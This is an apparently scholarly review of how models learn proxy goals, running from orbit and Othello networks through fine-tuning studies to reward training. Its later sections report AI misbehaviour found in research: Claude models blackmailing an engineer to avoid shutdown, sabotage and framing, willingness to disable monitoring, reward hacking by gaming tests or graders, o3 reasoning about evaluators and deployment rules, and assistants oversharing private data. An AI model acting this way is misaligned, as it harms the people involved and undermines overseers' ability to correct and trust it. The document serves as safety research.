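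### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict its training data almost perfectly and still lack the general rule that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, and the network predicted the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

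The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the true forces at 1 percent of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its predictions were poor, though a network that already organized orbits by mass and distance should have needed little more training than this.

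They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One made the force depend only on cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). When a comparison model received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly, the same search found the correct law every time.

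The network may not contain any of the five formulas. This kind of search returns a formula for any input, and if the predictions are poor, a slightly different sample can produce a completely different formula. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. It is safer to conclude that the network had no single law it could carry over to the new task.

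*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the model in the first experiment didn't learn the law of gravitation, a question that experiment left open. Predicting positions doesn't require the law. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A lack of information in the orbits is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an earlier network, cited by Vafa and colleagues, recovered the law from orbital data after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

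The force test shows a capability failure, because the network did its training task correctly but could not do a new one. Newton's law was also never its intended goal in the sense used for the game agents. The researchers hoped the network would find the law, but they trained it only to predict positions.

Their experiments with the board game Othello come closer to showing a proxy. Networks trained on lists of moves predicted a legal next move about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned some of them to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same next moves as the real board. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves.

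A network can predict legal moves if it knows only which moves are legal in each position, but that isn't enough to say which player has more pieces. Networks that came closer to grouping positions by the actual board also learned to answer questions like this one better. The set of legal moves had become a proxy for the board. This is a case of learning a wrong rule for a fixed task, and it became visible only when the researchers changed the task.

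### When grammar reveals the subject

The orbit and Othello networks were not trained on ordinary language. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a proxy in language models, a link between a sentence's grammatical form and its topic. In their controlled experiment, they fine-tuned pretrained OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, on next-token prediction. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can teach, but not what the models had learned from pretraining alone.

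They took pairs such as Catalonia and Spain from a database of facts and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. One pattern was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". After training on 21,606 examples, the models had to complete facts in the usual pattern, in the same pattern with opposite or random words, and in a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. The shares of correct answers for the versions that started as base models were:

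| Weights | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, opposite words | Usual pattern, random words | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

Reversing the meaning of the words barely changed accuracy, while changing the pattern cut it by 49 to 62 percent. In the paper's most memorable example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but scores for random words were low, so this answer was not typical of the experiment.

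When Catalonia appeared in the pattern for "what kind of thing is this?", a version of the model already trained as an assistant answered "province" instead of the correct answer, "Spain". It had apparently inferred a different question from the grammar and answered that question competently.

But "province" is arguably a reasonable answer. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences that don't mention the relation between the two things, so the grammatical pattern was the only clue to which fact they wanted. The experiment clearly shows that the models used this clue, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so when the words state the question.

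The researchers also tested finished assistants on patterns from a public training set. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights identified a message's sentiment correctly in 85 percent of cases with reworded familiar patterns and 48 percent with reworded unfamiliar ones. Some of this gap comes from how they defined familiarity. The controlled experiment is better evidence, and it shows a model learning a wrong rule for a fixed task.

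### Examples that fit two tasks

A prompt can create the same ambiguity without changing a model's weights, as it did with Gopher's question-asking. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied this systematically in GPT-3, by then an older model. The study compared the base model with an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions.

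Each prompt contained 16 examples with the label 0 or 1, and two features predicted the labels equally well. In one task, the intended feature was whether the first of two sentences implied the second. But all the examples with one label might also come from government documents, and all those with the other from fiction. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 cases in which the two features disagreed. The figures below are the shares of cases in which each model followed the unintended feature, so 50 percent means no preference:

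| Unintended feature | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Government document or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government document or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Overlap in words between the sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model relied much more on the type of source than on the logical relation between the sentences. But base models do not always rely on superficial features. When the task was to judge reviews, both models generally relied on whether the review was positive, rather than on its length, its punctuation or whether it contained the word "food".

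Differences in ability may explain this. Recognizing a good review is easy, but judging logical implication is hard enough that Si and colleagues left out smaller models, which often did no better than chance at it. In a later test, they replaced half of the 16 examples with separating examples, which raised the base model's use of the intended feature from 39.5 to 52.4 percent across all tasks except the reviews. A model that still performs near chance after eight separating examples may be unable to do the intended task, so some of these results are probably capability failures.

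Adding an explanation to each example raised the figure slightly more, by 14.4 points, while an instruction naming the intended feature raised it by only 1.6 points. Instructions worked much better on the instruction-tuned version, as one would expect from its training.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler test to check whether a language model that fails a task lacks the ability to do it. The model saw examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, where the right answer could be either the first number or the even one. A second set of prompts removed the ambiguity by using [3, 4] → 4. On the same test lists, the model chose the even number 94 percent of the time after the clear examples and never after the ambiguous ones. It could evidently pick out even numbers, so it failed after the ambiguous examples because it followed the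 wrong rule.

As with Gopher, calling the rule wrong is debatable, because "take the first number" fits every ambiguous example. The same is true of Si and colleagues' prompts, which left unclear whether the labels stood for implication or the type of source.

Newer models are still sensitive to ambiguous examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports tests of two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion weights, on two tasks. In both tasks, accuracy was higher when the examples fitted only one rule than when they fitted several. The gap generally grew with more examples in the prompt. Adding examples is therefore a poor substitute for choosing examples that fit only one rule, just as thousands of CoinRun levels did not help while the coin stayed in the same place.

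Like the Gopher test, these experiments can't show that pretraining gave a model a lasting proxy. Any later training could influence which rule the model prefers, as the two versions of GPT-3 show.

### When other text corrects the rule

The closest counterpart to CoinRun in pretraining is an experiment on English grammar. To turn "The dog has slept" into a question, a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules produce "Has the dog slept?" They differ for "The dog that can swim has slept", where the main-clause rule gives "Has the dog that can swim slept?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim has slept?"

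*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models from scratch by next-token prediction on artificial English in which every question fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences that separated the rules. Each combination of settings had 80 models that differed only in their random seeds. The models tended to fall into two groups, those that applied the main-clause rule to the new sentences and those that did not, so a single training run is not enough to establish which rule models will learn from a set of texts. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents with different seeds all failed in the same way.

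*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the rest of the training text affected which rule models learned. They learned the main-clause rule when more of the sentences had a clause in the middle, like the one about the swimming dog. Simpler sentences with the extra clause at the end, such as "The dog has chased the cat that can swim", led them to the surface rule. The questions themselves fit both rules, so the evidence that decided between them came from sentences that were not questions. The coin agents had no such additional evidence, because they trained only on one task with one coincidence.

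Counting the examples that separate a proxy from the intended rule therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will learn the proxy in pretraining. Even if the two coincide in one kind of text, the model may still learn the intended rule if other text teaches the structure that rule depends on. Other text can also push the model toward the proxy, as happened with the simpler sentences.

When the training sentences had little variety in structure, the models memorized patterns that didn't generalize reliably. With more variety, they settled on a general rule, but whether it was the right one depended on how complex the sentences were. The length of training can also matter. *Sometimes I am a Tree* cites earlier work in which models first followed the surface rule and switched to the structural one after much longer training.

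In these experiments, the model learned a wrong rule for a fixed task. They resemble CoinRun more than the other pretraining studies do because the training text was correct, two rules fitted it equally well, and researchers could name both in advance. But the model does not pursue a goal here, since it only produces one sentence and faces no obstacle it could find a way around.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) also examines variety, using artificial text that combines facts with sentence templates. The models had to recall facts in templates where they had never seen them, much as Shaib and colleagues' models had to complete facts in unfamiliar patterns. When the training text had too little variety, the models could lose the facts, the regularities of the template, or both. Greater variety gave better results only with enough training, and moderate variety worked best when training was short.

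The researchers also found that suitable weights existed at every level of variety, so the networks could represent a solution, but training failed to find it. Retraining only the last layer on more varied text did not fix the problem. If this holds for ordinary language models, light fine-tuning may not remove a weakness caused by narrow pretraining.

Models trained on next-token prediction can also learn the intended structure well. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes GPT models trained on strings from artificial grammars. In samples of 20,000 strings, the models' output was as varied as strings from the grammar, which is strong evidence that they had not merely memorized a small set of patterns.

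Making a model larger doesn't have the same effect as giving it more varied text. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), misleading associations in training text cause confident, consistent errors that persist as models grow. Shaib and colleagues' results fit this. When they reworded sentences in a way that also changed the grammar, their base models' accuracy on the familiar type of fact rose from 0.47 at 1 billion weights to 0.81 at 13 billion. But the accuracy lost when the rewordings belonged to another type of fact also rose, from 0.05 to 0.26. The larger model handled new wording better but still depended on the link between wording and subject.

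The same training text contains the same coincidences whatever the size of the model, so there is little reason to expect size alone to remove a proxy. Developers usually increase the amount and variety of text along with model size, which makes it hard to tell from a series of commercial models which change helped.

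## What do models learn from fine-tuning examples that fit two lessons?

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage of next-token training that most resembles CoinRun, because the same coincidence can appear in every training example. A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it can learn lessons from the examples that a new network could not.

Two older experiments used BERT and RoBERTa. Unlike models trained on next-token prediction, these models learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and in fine-tuning they learned to choose a label instead of writing a response. The experiments are still useful because both research teams checked whether the models had the abilities they failed to use.

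### The same words in a different order

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that the second sentence uses only words from the first. The word-matching method fails if the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

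The standard training set had 392,702 examples. The shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong one in 261. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation. That left 128 examples, about one in 3,000 of the full set, that clearly counted against the first shortcut.

BERT scored 84 percent on the ordinary test after fine-tuning on this set. McCoy and colleagues then wrote 30,000 new pairs with overlapping words, half of which contradicted the shortcut. BERT was nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing when it didn't. It got 0 percent on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

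Earlier tests suggested that the same model could tell a subject from an object, so it probably had the knowledge it needed. The new pairs were hard for people too. Online workers got only 76 percent right, but they scored almost the same on both halves, so they weren't using the shortcut.

When the researchers added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training set, BERT did very well on the new pairs without getting worse on the ordinary test. They also tried leaving some kinds of sentence out of the additions, with mixed results. In one case, none of the added passive sentences implied the second sentence in the pair. BERT then got 0 percent on passive sentences that did, apparently because the examples that removed one proxy had taught it a new one, that a passive means "no".

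This case has most of the features of the coin failure. The labels were correct, the researchers named the proxy in advance, the proxy predicted the model's errors, and examples that separated it from the intended rule weakened the model's reliance on it. But as in the grammar experiments, the model learned a wrong rule for a fixed task and had no opportunity to pursue a goal.

### More pretraining, fewer corrections

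*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pretraining affects which of two features a model picks when both fit the training examples. Its 20 tasks each paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the", while every sentence labeled 0 had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features.

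The researchers first used unambiguous tasks to check that each model could learn each feature by itself, and left out the results of models that couldn't. This makes it unlikely that models preferred the superficial feature because they were unable to learn the other one.

They pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. In some training sets, they replaced up to 1 percent of the examples with separating ones that supported the grammatical feature:

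| Words in pretraining | Share of separating examples at which the grammatical feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed with none |

Most models could recognize the grammatical features after little pretraining, but they needed far more before they tended to use them. A pretrained model that has the concept of the intended goal may therefore still learn the proxy, although more pretraining seems to make this mistake easier to correct. The public RoBERTa had also trained on news and web text that the other models lacked, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of its stronger tendency to use grammatical features.

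The preference also depended on the superficial feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but most relied heavily on capital letters. The public RoBERTa usually did not rely on the word "the", even when that word predicted the label perfectly. When capitals competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa needed 10 separating examples in 10,000 to rely on the verbs, and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

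### A helpful assistant that shares too much

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants, comes closer to the coin experiment because it concerns what a model does and not only how it labels a sentence. It paired each of 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, with two equally useful responses. In one response the assistant looked through whatever emails and files it needed, and in the other it asked the user for permission first.

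The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on one of the two sets of responses. The first set violated no one's privacy, since a personal assistant may normally read its employer's files. But its responses fit two rules, "use any information that helps" and "use information where that is appropriate".

The test had 493 scenarios in which an assistant had to decide whether sharing something was appropriate. Models that had learned to look things up freely lost an average of 70 percent of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98 percent. Models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini had probably learned to share, because a model that had merely become confused about privacy would still have guessed right some of the time.

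Goel and colleagues call this a subtle form of goal misgeneralization, and they have a good case. The training examples were correct but fit two rules, and the models followed the wrong one in situations unlike an office. Comparing them with the cautious models slightly exaggerates the effect, because asking for permission is itself an example of respecting privacy. Fine-tuning on school mathematics is a more neutral comparison, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percent.

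Two ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Fine-tuning on conversations about emotional situations lowered two GPT models' accuracy on the privacy test by 20 to 24 percent, and fine-tuning on customer-service conversations lowered it by 17 to 19 percent. The models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2 percent, and they kept their general knowledge, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have missed the drop in privacy accuracy.

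It is less certain that the models were still capable of the intended behaviour. Goel and colleagues describe them as losing the ability to reason about privacy, and report that fine-tuning damaged the processing the network uses to distinguish private information. If so, this is partly a capability failure. It would help to know whether a short reminder in the prompt restores the old behaviour, because under Shah and colleagues' definition that would mean the models still had the ability.

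### Insecure code and bad taste

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning models on responses containing code with security holes, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

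Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so practice at programming was not responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not have it either, so the code alone was not enough. The difference must have come from what the conversation implied about the assistant, which was helping the user in the educational examples but slipping security holes into the user's program in the original ones.

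The training data fit two lessons, roughly "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Whether the feedback was correct depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted a good programming assistant, the examples were wrong, and some of the bad behaviour just copies them. If they wanted a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, the examples were correct and the general malice is a misgeneralization. Only the second case resembles CoinRun, and hardly anyone outside a laboratory would want that model.

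Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a case that avoids this difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature with eccentric answers. For example, the assistant might say it liked out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, even though the answers were harmless. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

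*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on unpopular tastes raised the average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. The score averages four measures, which cover truthfulness, answers to eight open questions, willingness to disable monitoring and willingness to frame a colleague. An answer to the open questions counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. This rule excludes the most obvious capability failures, such as gibberish, but it can't show whether the remaining answers serve a common goal.

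### A new character or a damaged one?

"Move right" summarizes what the coin agents did in almost every test level. A similar summary is harder to find for a model that has bad taste in music, gets facts wrong and is willing to frame a colleague. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats its training examples as signs of a malicious assistant and shifts towards being one. On this version of the character view, the common element would be a personality rather than a particular aim.

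*Self-Modeling Interventions* disputes that the new personality is coherent. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most no longer reliably named their developer, and their answers fell into dozens of distinct groups. Nearly all the models also fell to about chance at telling their own summaries from another model's. When the researchers confused a model about which summaries were its own, later fine-tuning on harmful or eccentric data made it more misaligned. They conclude that the fine-tuning mostly destabilizes the Assistant character and doesn't replace it with an evil one.

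The way the misalignment went away fits this conclusion. After GPT-4.1 had trained on unpopular tastes, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of one of four ordinary tasks: giving correct financial advice, giving correct medical advice, answering general-knowledge questions, or recognizing its own summaries. Each task brought the average down from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, although none had anything to do with taste. The CoinRun researchers had to move the coin during training to weaken the proxy, but for GPT-4.1 almost any sensible task was enough, as if it returned the model to an earlier state. The other two models recovered more unevenly, and correct advice generally worked best for them.

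But the evidence from self-descriptions is mixed. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still described itself consistently unless the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, so misalignment doesn't require a visibly confused identity. A model with a confused identity could also have a consistent aim, just as a swindler can use many names. The paper also cites other researchers' finding that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop a shared internal pattern, which is easier to explain if the models share more than disorder.

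Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a language model can learn a much broader lesson from its examples than anyone intended. It is weaker evidence of a goal failure like the one in CoinRun, because it can be explained without a single proxy goal and researchers did not predict the pattern before they saw it.

### An instruction that accounts for the behaviour

Tan and colleagues also found that an added instruction can change what a model learns from the same responses. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with correct answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model also used Spanish and capitals for many other kinds of questions. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the test questions did not, the model answered in English and often still used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the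 opposite effect.

Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. Warstadt and colleagues had used "inoculation" to mean adding examples that separate the two lessons, but Tan and colleagues added none, so every training response was still in Spanish and in capitals.

The method also worked when only some examples had the instruction. After training on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

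Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. This fits next-token training, where updates are proportional to 1 − p and so weaken as the right token's probability, p, rises. For the choice of language alone, if the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05, making it about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the push towards them remains.

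The control experiments support this explanation. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar instruction that mentioned code without errors did not. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

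Fine-tuning with the general instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In each case, the model still showed the narrow behaviour it was trained on when the instruction was absent. The same effect would explain Betley and colleagues' educational control. There, a security lesson accounts for the insecure code, so the model can make that code likely without becoming malicious.

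Inoculation does not completely remove the broader lesson. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out general misalignment in an inoculated model, even though that prompt had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for anything malicious. They could not explain why. Testing with only ordinary prompts would have made the inoculation look more complete than it was.

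Another difference from CoinRun is that the language model could learn both features and display both in the test, since a response can be in Spanish and in capitals at once. The coin agents had to go either to the coin or to the wall. Developers can use inoculation prompting to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait along with a wanted one, but it has not been shown to determine which of two conflicting goals a model learns. It also requires a model that understands the instruction, which the coin agents could not have read.

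### The same refusal for different reasons

Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had encouraged this behaviour by mistake, whether other parts of the training had generalized badly, or whether the safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model could act on its own, for instance by sending emails.

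The safety training examples came only from conversations, so they fit both "behave well in conversation" and "behave well". The models were also competent in the tests, since they read the emails, found the engineer's secret and worked out how to use it. But Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehavior came from pretraining, not from a proxy learned in safety training. In their view, when the safety training didn't cover a situation, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

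The coin agents had no earlier training. Brown and Young's maze agents are a better comparison, because they kept the value of "red" when no red object appeared in the second stage.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several sets of fine-tuning examples on Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are averages over three kinds of test, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

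| Fine-tuning examples | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI passes up a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI does the right thing every time in scenarios very similar to the tests, but the reasons differ. In many of the plainer responses, the AI ignored the chance to misbehave, which could mean it had good values or that it had not considered misbehaving. To get the better responses, the researchers told the model to think about ethics and rules, then removed this instruction before training. Results were similar when a subset of the datasets had exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the improvement did not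 come from having more examples.

This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' result on their odd-one-out task, where an explanation determined which of several equally good features an agent learned. An action alone often fits many rules, and a stated reason eliminates some of them. "Reason" here means the explanation in the response, since the model's separate hidden reasoning was switched off.

The advice examples were the most efficient, although they looked the least like the tests. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Their quality mattered a great deal. As the last step in making them, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

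Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that training on close copies of a test can teach a narrow lesson. This training reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. But we would expect this result if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned to refuse the kind of temptation found in the tests as a proxy for acting well.

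Kutasov and colleagues report that training on good responses reduced misbehaviour more when the responses came after an instruction to be ruthless. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation, that training on a less surprising response changes the model less. A good response is more surprising after an instruction to be ruthless, so training on it should change the model more.

### Documents about AI systems

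If models fall back on what they have read about AI, changing what they read should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying how much of the pretraining text for 6.9-billion-parameter models discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

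The documents describe how AI systems behave, and a model that later writes as an AI system uses what it has learned about them. If most AIs in its training text deceive people, deception is a reasonable prediction of what comes next. Nobody intended the model to apply descriptions of other systems to its own conduct. This failure differs from the one in CoinRun because the documents contain no intended goal that a proxy could resemble.

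OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same idea on a model the size of its o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many about misaligned AI, while a third got no extra documents. All three then received fine-tuning and reward training on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training. They did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so the documents had not damaged their abilities.

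On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. On a more varied set of chat tests, the two copies with extra documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without them. On tests that required carrying out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Training on documents about misbehaviour had therefore not made the model misbehave in general. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that both kinds of document make alignment more prominent, and that this matters more than which action the AI in the document takes.

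Anthropic had better results with its own documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator explains the AI's reasons. None of the texts was about blackmail, but a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reward training on harmlessness.

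The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test in which OpenAI's copy trained on aligned documents did clearly better than the one trained on misaligned documents. Anthropic's texts explained at length the values behind the behaviour, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios about a choice between a good and a bad action. In later training, Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. Neither company put both kinds of document through the same later training, so it is unclear which of these differences matters. OpenAI's researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better if used earlier, during pretraining.

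## Does the failure return when a pretrained model is trained by reward?

Training a pretrained language model by reward can leave it skilfully pursuing something its developers did not want. The best evidence concerns one proxy goal, getting approval from whatever grades the model's outputs. It is harder to say whether this is the same failure as in CoinRun, because the CoinRun agents were trained on a correct reward, and developers of language models can seldom be sure that their reward was correct.

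### Was the reward wrong, or the goal?

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair programs and rewards it whenever a set of tests passes. If the model can also pass a few training tasks by editing the test file, and it collects the reward that way, it has hacked a flawed reward. Now suppose that no training task allowed this, so every reward went to a real repair. The model could still have learned "make the tests pass" instead of "repair the program". It would then edit the tests when it later got the chance, which would be goal misgeneralization.

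The developer could tell these two models apart only from their training records, and finding no rewarded tricks there wouldn't prove that there were none. The two failures can also occur together. A few rewarded tricts may teach a model to satisfy checkers in general, which it may then do in situations that no reward covered. The flawed reward explains how the goal arose but doesn't explain how far it spread. Most of the language-model cases in this section combine both failures.

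The grader's approval is also an unusual proxy, because training on examples where it differs from the intended goal can't remove it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 percent of levels, agents that only ran right lost reward there. But when the grader's approval differs from the intended goal, the grader is rewarding the wrong thing, so training on that example would strengthen the proxy. If the developers correct the grader, the two no longer differ in that example. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. In a shorter post about the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that even a perfect grader might not be enough, since the model could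 still go wrong where nobody grades it.

### Language models in a grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used games that distinguish the two failures. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text for language models. Each game has an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In some games the two rewards differ, which makes the training reward flawed, while in others they are identical.

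The researchers used group relative policy optimization to train four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Boat Race, a boat is meant to go round a track and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, observed reward settled at about 22 while hidden reward ended near 0. Before training, the models had scored near the minimum and showed no such gap.

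A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game, earning 24.07 in observed reward and 48.42 in hidden reward. Going round the track therefore earned about as much observed reward, which was the reward used in training, as stepping back and forth. Training on this flawed reward hardly favoured the trick, but did not discourage it either.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. A network that starts from random weights tries many different moves, whereas a pretrained model can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries a full lap. Reward training can't strengthen behaviour that the model never produces. Rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore and showing it more of its past moves did not remove the failures in the games where the researchers tried these changes. A small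 bonus for less predictable outputs didn't help either, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

The researchers also trained the models on two games with a correct reward. In one, obstacles move between training and testing, and models of every size did well. In the other, the player has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The smaller models went straight into the water, apparently because water ends the game just as the goal does, and every step carries a penalty, so dying quickly loses fewer points than a long walk. In one of three runs, the largest model learned to find the goal reliably. The models that headed for the water also scored poorly in training, so they had not learned a proxy that worked until conditions changed. Goal misgeneralization did not appear in either game, but two games are too few to rule it out, and neither contained a planted coincidence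 like the coin's position.

### Thinking about the grader

Larger models can form a proxy goal that a small grid agent could not, such as doing what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues asked a partly trained version of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, for a random odd number. A stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4.

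OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by acting on knowledge that their character doesn't have. In March 2026, OpenAI reported how this reasoning developed during a part of o3's reward training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

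In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although its training included no alignment tasks. These remarks never appeared in tests of ability, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. In one test, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase was not simply a result of the model writing more.

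The increase also depended on which scores would block the model's deployment. In one test with a stated rule that a score above a certain threshold would block deployment, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated over training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, there was no significant increase.

More reasoning about graders did not necessarily lead to worse behaviour. In another test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

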